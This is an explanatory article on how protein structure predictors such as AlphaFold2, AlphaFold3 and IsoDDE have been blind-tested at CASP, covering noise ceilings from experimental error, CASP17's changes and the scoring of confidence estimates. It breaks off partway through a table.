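*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold2 works. The network takes in the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and any templates. It keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of residues, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. The updates to the pair table work on triangles of residues, because the distances between three points must be consistent for the shape to exist. A second part of the network treats each residue as a small rigid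 piece and moves all the pieces into place. The network then feeds its output back in and repeats the process. DeepMind trained it on structures from the PDB, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, and trained a new copy on the PDB plus the highest-confidence predictions.

### The size of the lead

AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) counts 92 protein domains. The best of AlphaFold2's five models scored above 90 on 58 of them and above 70 on 87. On the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives in the PDB, the median was 87, about 25 points above the next best predictions.

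Other measures lead to the same conclusion. The Z-scores below come from *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, the errors from the main AlphaFold2 paper, and the TM-scores, which range from 0 to 1, from *Protein Structure Prediction*.

| | AlphaFold2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Z-score | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| Median backbone error (ångströms) | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| Median error over all atoms (ångströms) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
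| Average TM-score, 87 domains | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 hardest domains | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for AlphaFold2's backbone error runs from 0.85 to 1.16 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The interval for the next best method starts at 2.7 ångströms. These errors are root-mean-square deviations over 95 per cent of the residues, so a loose tail on a protein has little effect on them.

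DeepMind's account gives the runner-up's total score as 90.8 rather than 92.1, but this makes no practical difference. AlphaFold2's Z-score averaged 2.65 per domain. If it had done no better than the average entrant on 57 of the 92 domains and averaged 2.65 on the other 35, it would still have come first. The choice between a minimum Z-score of −2 and one of 0, which decided the order for complexes in 2024, could not have changed the winner in 2020.

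### Why the test was convincing

The target structures were secret, and some laboratories had not finished working them out. They came from 39 research groups, so a dishonest entrant would have needed tips from many unconnected people to score this highly across the targets. The hardest targets also had no known related structures to copy, so memorisation, which can explain a high score on a retrospective benchmark, cannot explain AlphaFold2's median score of 87 on them.

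AlphaFold2's result is also unlikely to have been luck. Kryshtafovych and colleagues divided the 2020 targets into 96 evaluation units, and another group got a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold2 on only four of them. This is a demanding comparison, because it measures AlphaFold2 against the best of its many rivals on each unit. The units were not all independent, since nine of the targets were pieces of one large enzyme, an RNA polymerase, but counting those nine as one would still leave far too many wins to explain by chance.

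The rivals' scores also showed how difficult the targets were. Without them, a median of 92 might have meant only that the laboratories had sent in easy proteins that year. But David Baker's group at the University of Washington, among the most successful in the field, predicted the same proteins and averaged a TM-score of 0.61 on the hardest ones. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* also reports that newly solved structures in the PDB are on average easier to predict than most CASP targets.

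DeepMind had far more computing power than most academic groups, and because it entered as an expert group, it had weeks for each target instead of the 72 hours that servers had. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* points out that expert groups could also look at the servers' predictions before submitting their own. The servers' models were much worse than AlphaFold2's, however, so copying them would not have helped. These advantages affect how much credit DeepMind's algorithm deserves compared with its budget, but not whether the structures were right.

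Human judgement played a part in a few of the predictions. Researchers took weekly turns running the program and checking its output. Jumper and colleagues say that almost all the submissions came from the automated system without intervention, and they describe the exceptions in detail. One was the RNA polymerase, which is 2,180 residues long. Given the whole sequence, the network left part of the chain almost completely unfolded, because it had never trained on anything so long. The team predicted the pieces separately, using alignments cut from that of the full chain, and then gave some of the results back to the network as templates. The nine pieces averaged a GDT_TS of 85.4, compared with 67.4 when the network predicted each piece from its own alignment.

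DeepMind then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the new version scored 86.5 on the same pieces without help, though this comparison was retrospective. Later rounds gave stronger evidence that the program did not depend on its developers, because other people ran it blind as ColabFold and its typical score on single proteins matched AlphaFold3's.

Independent judges scored AlphaFold2's predictions under the label "group 427" before they knew whose they were. Several teams examined the same predicted structures. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports an average GDT_TS of 88 for AlphaFold2 over 96 targets, and DeepMind's own figure for its first-choice predictions, over 92 domains, is also 88. CASP publishes every predicted structure, so anyone could check either number.

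### A protein that nobody had solved

The assessors and organisers met online in August 2020, before the groups' names were revealed. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, summed up the position: "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory, at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, could test this because it had good X-ray data from crystals of a receptor in the membrane of an archaeon, a kind of single-celled microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure.

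CASP released the receptor to all entrants as target T1100. No one could leak its structure, because it had not yet been solved. The laboratory solved it readily using the predictions of group 427, which was AlphaFold2, as a starting model. AlphaFold2's model scored a GDT_TS of about 80, while the next best groups scored around 55. Those groups' models had roughly the right shape, but Lupas and colleagues found that they had too many local errors to be useful with the X-ray data.

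This experiment was a much better check than re-examining the scores. If DeepMind had obtained the other structures in advance, it would still have failed here. The experiment also directly tested whether the predictions were useful, since a model that is only roughly right can't be used to solve a structure from the experimental data.

T1100 is only one protein, and the assessors who chose it were also judging the round. The laboratory started from AlphaFold2's model when building the reference structure, but the X-ray data were years older than the prediction, and a wrong model would not have fitted them. T1100 was not the only such case. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (Kryshtafovych et al., 2021) lists four target structures that laboratories solved with the help of the 2020 CASP models, and a fifth, already solved, that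 the models helped to improve.

On target T1100, the best answers from 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups came from the same public server, tFold, run by the Chinese company Tencent. Some groups had made minor adjustments to its output.

### Release and replication

CASP requires entrants to reveal enough about their methods for others to recreate them. DeepMind published its full paper in July 2021. By the middle of that year, according to *Where to From Here?*, it had also released the network's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, nearly 250,000 predicted structures from several organisms.

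In the paper, Jumper and colleagues tested the program on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close template in it. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, compared with 0.96 at CASP. The error was higher at least partly because the test used whole chains, so mistakes in how domains fit together added to it. Developers' retrospective tests of their own programs had misled the field before, but this one could be compared with the earlier blind result, and the two roughly agreed.

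Baker's laboratory built its own network, RoseTTAFold. With Qian Cong's laboratory, it combined RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold to screen 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins, and the screen picked out 106 previously unidentified protein assemblies. Once outsiders could run AlphaFold2 on proteins they were studying, its credibility no longer depended on CASP alone.

### Had anyone "solved" protein folding?

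John Moult, CASP's co-founder, said in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that "In some sense the problem is solved." Fortune (2020) compared "solving protein folding" with DeepMind's earlier success at the board game Go, without any such qualification. In their overview of the round, Moult and his fellow organisers described a solution to the classical problem, "at least for single proteins".

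The 2020 result has held up well for single proteins. After the 2024 round, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* called the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved". The remaining difficulties include truncated sequences, irregular stretches of chain and proteins that change shape when they bind to something. As early as 2020, the organisers suspected that some differences between the best models and the reference structures came from errors in the references.

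Protein complexes were the most obvious gap. In 2020 the organisers saw little progress on them since the previous round. One of AlphaFold2's worst predictions for a single chain was of a protein from a bacterial flagellum, where 52 copies distort one another's shapes. CASP had not told entrants about the assembly, so they could not allow for it. DeepMind then retrained the system on complexes and released it as AlphaFold-Multimer. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that at least one group had a successful model for 31 per cent of the complexes in 2020 and for 90 per cent (37 of 41) in 2022. But the leading groups in 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, so the objection is weaker but still valid.

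Many proteins also move, and the objection still applies almost fully to them. Target T1024 in 2020 was a transporter, which opens to one side of a membrane and then to the other. AlphaFold2's first five predictions were nearly identical. To get the other shape, DeepMind's researchers had to supply only templates that showed it and remove nearly all of the alignment. In 2024 CASP had ten targets known to take several distinct shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the assessors counted five partial successes, only one of which gave an accurate structure for a shape that had not been seen before. In a separate challenge on a flexible link between two domains, none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

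Some critics said that AlphaFold2 predicts only the end of the folding process. This is true, and Lupas and colleagues agreed that the path a chain takes to its final shape was outside the program's scope. CASP has not tested predictions of that path, because the 2024 round compared predictions with finished structures, sets of shapes and binding strengths, and had no category for it. A related complaint was that AlphaFold2 relies on related sequences, whereas a protein in a cell folds without using them. Lupas and colleagues considered this a matter of semantics, but the reliance matters in practice. DeepMind found that predictions were less reliable with fewer than about 30 aligned sequences, and nearly all the groups that predicted complexes in 2024 still used alignments.

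Lupas and colleagues gave two answers to whether DeepMind had solved the problem, and both still look right. They thought it had for the static shapes of most proteins that fold, as long as the program could use the sequence and structure databases. They also called AlphaFold2 the first step on a new path rather than the last step on the old one.

### AlphaFold3, tested by someone else

When DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold3 in May 2024, the main evidence for it came from its developers' own benchmarks, in which it did slightly better than AlphaFold2 on proteins and considerably better on antibodies bound to their targets. DeepMind did not enter CASP16, but Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University ran the competition's targets through AlphaFold3's public web server and submitted the results, so the program was still tested blind.

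Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold3 averaged a GDT_TS of 87.1 on single proteins, against about 85.5 for methods based on AlphaFold2, and that a few targets accounted for the difference. On complexes it averaged a DockQ of 0.53, against 0.46 for ColabFold. But MassiveFold, which generates thousands of AlphaFold2 models per target, did about as well as AlphaFold3. So the developers' modest claim about proteins held up, though AlphaFold2 could close the gap with more computing.

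AlphaFold3's advantage also disappeared on the hardest targets, where it would have been most valuable. Its server ranked 38th on the hardest single proteins, behind ColabFold at 25th, and 35th on the hardest complexes, behind MassiveFold at 20th. The larger claim, about antibodies, is harder to judge because there were only eight immune targets, though AlphaFold3 did much better on them than ColabFold.

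Elofsson tested a public web server, which is not quite the same as testing what DeepMind could do with the program. The server could not handle targets over 5,000 units long, so he had to cut up the largest ones and join the pieces afterwards. When he used it to model complexes of several RNA chains, 72 per cent of the models had overlapping chains, and he discarded them. It offered only a few kinds of ligand, so he substituted the most similar one available, and he submitted his ligand models in a format that CASP did not score. AlphaFold3's main novelty was predicting molecules other than proteins, but for drug-like ligands the only CASP evidence is the assessors' control, which was not blind.

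For most users these details matter little. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* recommends the AlphaFold3 server as at or very close to the state of the art. The developer's benchmark results were only slightly exaggerated in this case, but it took an outsider's entry to establish that.

### Isomorphic's drug design engine

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system, with a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. The company said IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, the benchmark that had shown AlphaFold3 relied on memorised poses. On a set of 334 antibody complexes with little resemblance to known ones, it claimed 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold3. It also said IsoDDE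 was more accurate than slow physical simulations at predicting how tightly drugs bind.

Isomorphic ran these tests itself and presented no blind result. The claims may still be true. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building an open version of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that the system was a major advance and that he was especially impressed by the results on unfamiliar molecules. He added that "we know nothing of the details" (*‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*).

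The missing details affect how much we can conclude from the benchmark. Runs N' Poses measures how familiar a case is by comparing it with public structures only. Isomorphic says it uses public and synthetic data and tries to license other sources, and it has partnerships with several drug companies. If its training data included private structures of the same proteins, a case that was unfamiliar to AlphaFold3 might have been familiar to IsoDDE. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals raised the same uncertainty. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop the open-source rival Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is making gains without them.

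The least familiar band also has only 76 cases in the public version of Runs N' Poses, so doubling the success rate there might depend on a couple of dozen proteins. And a ratio such as 2.3 could describe a rise in the success rate from 10 to 23 per cent or from 40 to 92, which would mean very different things to a chemist.

Two of the three claims could be tested blind at CASP17, which opened registration seven weeks after the announcement and has separate assessors for immune complexes and drug-like ligands. Companies have reasons to stay out, since a blind test can go badly and CASP asks entrants to explain their methods. Isomorphic has said it does not plan to reveal how IsoDDE works. In 2018 and 2020, DeepMind accepted both the risk and the request to explain its methods, which is largely why its 2020 result was believed.

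## What happens when predictions are as accurate as the experiment?

Assessors measure how far a prediction is from a reference structure determined by experiment, which has errors of its own. These errors mattered little when predictions were off by 5 ångströms. But AlphaFold2's typical backbone error in 2020 was about 1 ångström, and experimental error can account for much of a gap that small. Even a perfect prediction would therefore score below the maximum, and the score it would get is called the noise ceiling.

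### How the ceiling arises

Take the position of one atom along one axis. If the prediction is off by m and the reference structure by e, the assessor sees a gap of m − e, and its square is m² − 2me + e². If the two errors are independent, the product me is positive about as often as it is negative, so the middle term disappears in an average over many atoms. This leaves

observed deviation² = model error² + experimental error²

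where each quantity is a root-mean-square value. The table shows what an assessor would see if the reference had an error of 0.8 ångströms. The GDT_TS column also assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for every residue, which real errors aren't.

| Model's true error (Å) | Observed deviation (Å) | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.15 | 66 |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 91 |
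| 0.25 | 0.84 | 94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 95 |

Halving the model's error from 2 ångströms to 1 adds 17 points. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the observed deviation only from 0.94 to 0.84 and adds about 3 points, barely more than the gap that chance alone could produce over the single proteins in one round. Removing the remaining error adds one more point.

An assessor who knows the experimental error can estimate a prediction's own error from its measured deviation, assuming the two errors are independent. AlphaFold2's median backbone deviation in 2020 was 0.96 ångströms. The same CASP score could reflect very different levels of accuracy. If the reference structures were off by 0.8 ångströms, AlphaFold2's own error was about 0.53, and it was more accurate than the laboratories. If they were off by 0.4, its error was about 0.87, more than twice theirs.

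The formula also holds only if the errors are independent, and they may not be if the laboratory started from a predicted model. Suppose the model's error is 0.5, the reference's is 0.8 and the correlation between them is 0.5. The observed deviation is then 0.70, which is better than the 0.8 a perfect prediction would score.

### The flat scores for single proteins

Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared the best prediction of each evaluation unit across the last three CASP rounds. The median GDT_TS was already above 90 in 2020. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold3. The organisers therefore attributed most of the remaining gap between prediction and experiment to experimental error.

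The pattern of improvement fits this explanation. The number of poor predictions kept falling while the top scores barely changed. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* attributes part of the 2024 gains to better alignments and to choosing which fragment of a long sequence to model, which are mostly ways of avoiding failures.

Flat scores alone can't show whether predictions have reached the accuracy of the experiments or the limit of the current methods. Nearly all the leading groups in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold, so they may have stalled together at AlphaFold's accuracy.

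The ceiling also does not explain the remaining failures, such as the low scores on some large and viral proteins. AlphaFold2 scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets. Three of these were viral, perhaps because AlphaFold3 depends less on a good alignment. Differences that large are well outside experimental error.

### When the laboratory was wrong

If the accuracy of the references limits the scores, some disagreements between prediction and reference should come from errors in the laboratory's structure. Assessors can check this against the measurements used to build it.

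Huang and colleagues did so for the NMR targets of the 2020 round. A researcher can check how well any model, whether from a laboratory or a predictor, accounts for the NMR measurements. Three targets had reference structures based on NMR, and the results were different for each:

- On T1055 the best prediction scored a GDT_TS of 90, so there was little to explain.
- On T1029 the best prediction scored only 47. AlphaFold2's model accounted for the measurements better than the submitted structure did, and Huang and colleagues used it to guide a new analysis of the data.
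- On T1027 the data showed that much of the protein was moving, so no single structure could have been fully right.

A fourth target, T1088, was a membrane protein of 238 residues. CASP gave entrants some of the NMR data on it. Some groups that ignored the data still produced models that fitted the data better than the models from groups that used it.

An error in the reference structure at least partly caused the GDT_TS of 47, a score that looks like a failed prediction. But this was one of three targets. Predictions have almost always agreed less well with NMR structures in recent rounds, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that the reasons are not fully understood. One reason may be errors in the references, and another may be that NMR measures proteins in solution, where they move more, while prediction programs were trained mainly on crystal structures.

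Structures from the other laboratory methods have also contained errors, but smaller ones. The crystal structure that a laboratory improved with the help of a CASP model in 2020 needed only local corrections. In 2024, the cryo-EM assessor suggested improvements to three structures, about 6 per cent of that year's cryo-EM targets, and the organisers describe such errors as minor.

The way these examples were found also favours the predictions, because researchers check a reference most closely when a good model disagrees with it. If the model and the reference share a mistake, nobody has a reason to check. The examples therefore show that reference errors exist and sometimes matter a great deal, but not how often they occur.

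### What the crystal data say about AlphaFold

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) judged the predictions less favorably in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, published in Nature Methods. They compared AlphaFold predictions directly with 102 crystallographic maps. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated the maps without using the structures laboratories had deposited.

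Many predictions matched the maps closely, but the average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the deposited structures. Some of the gap came from gradual distortion across the whole molecule, and correcting for this raised the average to 0.67. The rest came from local mistakes in the backbone and side chains, including some in regions AlphaFold had marked as highly reliable.

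The correlations slightly favour the deposited structures, because laboratories adjust these to fit the data from one crystal. Neighbouring molecules in a crystal press on a protein, and a prediction program has no information about them. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of structures of the same protein from crystals with different packing. These typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, whereas AlphaFold's predictions differed from the deposited structures by 1.0.

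A good test of whether a prediction is "as accurate as the experiment" is whether it lies as close to one experiment as a second experiment does. AlphaFold did not pass this test. Its median difference from the crystal structure was 1.0 ångströms, compared with 0.6 between two crystal structures of the same protein. If the two crystal structures in a pair have equal and independent errors, each has an error of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42 ångströms. AlphaFold's own error is then √(1.0² − 0.42²), or about 0.91 ångströms, roughly twice the laboratory's. This is a rough estimate, because the formula is for averages and these figures are medians.

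The same figure suggests that CASP predictions can still improve. GDT_HA works like GDT_TS but uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Against references with an error of 0.42 ångströms, a perfect prediction would score about 94. The top group for single proteins in 2024 averaged 77.4. Part of the gap comes from proteins that the group got wrong, and about half of the 2024 references came from cryo-EM, which is often less precise than the crystallography in Terwilliger's comparison. But the gap is too wide to attribute to reference error without measuring that error.

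The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things:

| | CASP16 organisers | Terwilliger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Best from any group for each unit | One AlphaFold prediction per protein |
| Compared with | Reference structure | Electron density map, and a second crystal structure |
| Measure | GDT_TS, which gives full marks within 1 ångström | Fit to the map, including side chains |
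| Conclusion | Most backbones are about as close as the references allow | Many details are less accurate than in an experiment |

The CASP figure is also better than any user could get, because an assessor can pick the best of more than a hundred groups' predictions only after seeing the experimental structure. GDT_TS ignores the errors that Terwilliger and colleagues were looking for. It gives full marks to an atom 0.9 ångströms out of place, but that error may well matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit around the atom.

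The claim that predictions have reached the ceiling is therefore plausible for the general course of the backbone but unsupported for the finer details. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* similarly reports "barely any space" for improvement in the backbones of single proteins, but finds that local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain difficult. A mutation often moves atoms by only a fraction of an ångström, so studying one requires more accuracy than GDT_TS can measure.

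### Scoring against the measurements

One way to avoid the ceiling is to score each prediction against the raw data instead of the reference structure. Crystallographers already do something similar with their own structures. They set aside some of the measurements, usually 5 to 10 per cent, build the structure from the others, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside. An assessor could run the same check on a prediction, and a prediction better than the laboratory's structure would score higher.

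However, the assessor has to calculate what data a given structure should produce, and that calculation has errors too. CASP16 had this problem with the flexible link that no group modelled successfully, a stretch of six residues in a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how much of the time the link spent in each. The assessors compared these collections with an NMR signal that depends on which way parts of the molecule point, and with small-angle X-ray scattering, which gives the overall dimensions of molecules in solution.

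Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the entries that best fitted the X-ray data did not rank highly on the NMR data. The entries may have been wrong in different ways, but the organisers say it is unclear how much experimental uncertainty contributed to the disagreement. The X-ray calculation, for example, needs an assumption about the water around the protein.

### Using two experiments

A second, independent experiment on the same molecule can be used to estimate the ceiling. If the two experiments have independent errors of 0.8 ångströms each, they will differ by 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13 ångströms. Dividing that difference by √2 gives the error of each experiment.

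With two experiments and a prediction, an assessor can go further and work out the prediction's own error. Call the prediction's deviations from experiments A and B d₁ and d₂, and the deviation between the experiments d₃. Each squared deviation is the sum of two squared errors, so adding d₁² and d₂² counts the prediction's error twice and each experiment's error once. Subtracting d₃² removes the experiments:

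model error² = (d₁² + d₂² − d₃²) / 2

If d₁ and d₂ are both 0.94 and d₃ is 1.13, the model's calculated error is 0.5. The assessor can therefore tell that the prediction is more accurate than either experiment without having a correct structure to compare it with.

The method again requires the two laboratories' errors to be independent. If both made the same mistake, the prediction will look worse than it is, and if both built their structures from the same predicted model, it will look better. The second problem is likely to grow as more laboratories start from AlphaFold models, so assessors will need to know how each reference structure was produced.

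CASP used a simpler version of this idea in 2024. Target R1260 was a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, and groups had to predict the water and ions around it. Twelve groups made 18 submissions, most of them collections of more than 100 arrangements. The assessors turned each submission into an average density and used four measures to compare it with the results of two independent cryo-EM studies. They used the agreement between the two studies to estimate the best that a prediction could achieve.

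The predictions fell considerably short of that level, so noise in the experiments was not the main obstacle. The assessors could conclude this only because they had measured the ceiling. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues list several things besides poor simulation that may have lowered the scores, including radiation damage, movement of the RNA and uncertainty about exactly what the solution contained. If radiation caused the same damage in both studies, for instance, their results would agree with each other better than either agreed with the undamaged molecule, and the estimated ceiling would be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because both studies contain noise and a perfect prediction would not, so the prediction could agree with each study better than the studies agreed with each other.

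### Harder problems

The other option is to move to tasks on which predictions are still far less accurate than experiments. Predicting protein complexes seems to be one. The best predictions for the 40 complexes in 2024 had a median interface contact score of about 0.8 out of 1. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say they have no data on the ceiling for this score, but they think it is higher than 0.8. Researchers could estimate it from complexes that laboratories have solved more than once.

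Predictions are further from experimental accuracy for molecules that take several shapes. In the five partial successes of 2024, at least some groups modelled both reference shapes with a TM-score above 0.75, according to *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16*, the assessment of these targets. That standard is lenient, because two states of the same protein can resemble each other that closely. Predictors generally missed the details that distinguish one state from another. The exception was T1214, a barrel-shaped protein whose strands bend inwards to touch a ligand, for which the structure without the ligand was already available as a template. Predictions for a protein–DNA complex and several RNA targets stayed below 0.75.

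The most successful groups generated many AlphaFold2 models from improved alignments and then selected among them. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that a molecule may have more shapes than laboratories have observed. A prediction that matches neither reference may show a real state that nobody has captured, and an assessor would have to mark it wrong. An imperfect reference for a single rigid protein has a smaller effect, lowering a correct prediction's score by a few points.

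Progress on the harder tasks may depend mainly on data. The organisers note that no other category has as much training data as single proteins. The supply for drug-like molecules could grow quickly, since the OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 experimental protein-ligand structures within five years. If it succeeds, predictions of ligand poses may also approach the accuracy of the experiments, and assessors will need to know how accurate those experiments are.

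### What CASP17 changed

For the 2026 round, CASP acknowledged that the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau". It arranged its categories around the areas where deep learning was still weak:

- The new category for immune complexes included T-cell receptors as well as antibodies and nanobodies.
- The ligand category continued, and the organisers asked for new kinds of ligand chemistry as well as sets of compounds for one protein.
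- The nucleic acid category was to run in coordination with challenges on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.
- Molecules with several shapes remained a category, with one group of targets judged against finished structures and another against lower-resolution data.
- Ordinary single proteins lost their separate place. A category for difficult proteins and complexes covered membrane proteins, those with few known relatives, and assemblies of more than 1,000 residues.

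The change affected what people submitted. Partway through the season, 3,371 of the 25,945 submissions to CASP, or 13 per cent, were predictions of single protein structures, compared with 38 per cent over the whole 2024 round.

Harder tasks give groups room to improve, but the references are still noisy, and some are less certain than a good crystal structure. For the lower-resolution targets, CASP planned to calculate the data that each predicted collection of shapes should produce and compare them with the measurements. In 2024, the results of such a comparison for the flexible link were hard to interpret. Entries in CASP17 could therefore cluster well below full marks, and unless the assessors have estimated the highest score the measurements allow, they will not know whether the methods or the measurements are responsible.

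### The first claims from CASP17

The fullest early account of the results comes from the joint Nankai and Tianjin team, whose claims 毛 and 杨 reported on 30 November 2026:

| Task | Claimed result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | First on overall score and on accuracy of the whole structure |
| Number of copies of each chain | First on accuracy |
| Immune complexes, and complexes overall | First in the first stage and in both stages combined |
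| Protein–nucleic acid complexes | First among servers, both stages combined |
| Estimating the accuracy of models of protein complexes and nucleic acids | First on all three sets of models |

The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional related sequences, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the resulting structures. The leading groups in 2024 made most of their gains in similar ways.

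The list includes no claim to first place for ligands, for the structures of RNA on its own or for molecules with several shapes, and it gives places without scores. The lead behind a first place for single proteins could be smaller than the error in the references, particularly if the leading groups were as close together as in the previous two rounds. The claim about immune complexes is more interesting, since the best group in 2024 succeeded on only five of eight targets, but a team can come first in a category where every group does badly. To tell whether the plateau has ended, readers will need the assessors' figures for how many immune complexes the best groups got right and how AlphaFold3 did on the same targets.

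## How is a system's confidence in its own predictions tested?

The CASP17 figures will show how often each method was right on that year's targets, but a biologist who runs one of those methods on a new protein has no reference structure and needs to know whether that particular prediction is right. CASP considers a structure without reliable accuracy estimates "of very limited value". Researchers also use these estimates to choose which predictions to publish. The Scientist reports that researchers recently added almost two million "high-confidence" predictions of protein complexes to the free online AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. Laboratories will probably never check most of them.

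CASP entrants submit accuracy estimates with their predicted structures, using the B-factor column of the structure file, where crystallographers record how blurred each atom's position is. For years, entrants had to estimate each position's error in ångströms. That error depends on how the assessor lays the prediction over the reference, and assessors choose the evaluation units only afterwards, so entrants were estimating a quantity that nobody had fully defined. The lDDT avoids this problem because it needs no overlay. AlphaFold2's developers chose to predict it, and in 2022 CASP made the predicted lDDT, or pLDDT, its standard. Entrants commit to their estimates before the reference arrives, and assessors then calculate the real lDDT and compare it with the estimates.

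CASP introduced a separate category for judging other groups' models in 2006, and 52 groups took part in the 2018 round (Cheng 2019, *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP13*).

### How AlphaFold estimates its own errors

AlphaFold2 learns to produce pLDDT, its confidence score, while it learns to predict structures. It trains on proteins whose structures are known, so the training software can calculate the real lDDT of each residue in a predicted structure. A small extra part of the network predicts that score from the network's internal description of the residue, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. It assigns a probability to each of 50 ranges of the score, and pLDDT is the probability-weighted average. For a new protein, the real score is unavailable, but the network can still predict it.

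By convention, a pLDDT of 90 or more means high confidence, 70 to 90 means confident, 50 to 70 means low, and anything below 50 means very low. The lowest values often mark stretches of the protein chain with no fixed shape.

Since lDDT barely penalizes wrong hinge angles, a predicted structure can have a high pLDDT throughout even if its two halves sit at the wrong angle. AlphaFold therefore also produces the predicted aligned error (PAE), a table with an entry for every pair of residues. The entry for residues i and j estimates the error in j's position, in ångströms, when the predicted and real structures are aligned at i. Two well-predicted domains joined by an uncertain hinge have low PAE within each domain and high PAE between them.

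A table of 90,000 numbers for a 300-residue protein is awkward to use, so AlphaFold condenses it. The pTM estimates the TM-score of the whole structure. For complexes, the ipTM uses only pairs of residues in different chains:

ipTM = the highest value, over all residues i, of the average of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / d₀)²)

The average runs over every residue j in the other chains, and d₀ is a length that depends on the number of those residues. If d₀ is 5 ångströms, a pair with a PAE of 2 contributes 0.86, one with a PAE of 5 contributes 0.5, and one with a PAE of 20 contributes 0.06. A long floppy tail can therefore lower the ipTM even when the chains meet in the right place. A newer score, ipSAE, reduces this effect by leaving out pairs with a high PAE.

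### How to mark an estimate

The most direct measure is the average gap between the estimated score and the real one. The 2024 assessors chose the root-mean-square gap over a correlation because users read the numbers literally. An estimator that scores every residue 10 points too high correlates perfectly with the real scores but would still mislead users.

Assessors also measure how well confidence estimates separate accurately predicted residues from poorly predicted ones. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen accurate residue has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

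For choosing among several models of the same protein, assessors use the loss. This is the real score of the best model available minus the real score of the model that the estimator rated best. Suppose there are five:

| Model | Estimated lDDT | Real lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The estimator picks A, but B is the best, so the loss is 0.86 − 0.81 = 0.05. The average gap between the estimates and the real scores is 0.044. A second estimator that estimated every model's score exactly 0.3 too low would have zero loss, because it ranks the models correctly, but its average error would be 0.3. It would be better for picking one of the five models but poor for deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

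Loss also depends on which score is used and on the set of models. *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a complex, H1213, for which the MIEnsembles-Server group chose a model with a TM-score of 0.976, a loss of 0.011 compared with the best model. The group's loss was 0.05 on a version of GDT_TS for complexes. If all the models of a protein are nearly identical, every choice gives a small loss.

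### What CASP16 found

Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, first checked the confidence estimates that 54 groups gave for their own protein models, using 93 evaluation units. All the best results came from the 25 groups that mostly gave a separate value for each atom. The assessors asked the leading groups about their methods and learned that all of them had used AlphaFold3, which works atom by atom. They found little sign that groups had altered AlphaFold's confidence scores, so the ranking mainly reflected which version of AlphaFold each group had run.

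One group, PLMfold, seemed to have improved on AlphaFold3's estimates. In their conference slides, *EMA assessment for CASP16*, Read, Studer and Fadini said PLMfold "could be doing something interesting". Before publishing, they found that the advantage disappeared without the three most favourable of the 93 targets, and they thought it could be largely random.

The confidence estimates were useful as well as accurate. A crystallographer who uses a predicted model to solve a structure can use them to give less weight to its doubtful parts. For AlphaFold3's models, weighting by one estimate per residue raised the assessors' measure of usefulness from 13.0 to 16.3, and weighting by one per atom raised it to 17.6.

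CASP16 set three further tasks for groups judging other people's models:

| Task | What groups estimated | Models |
|---|---|---|
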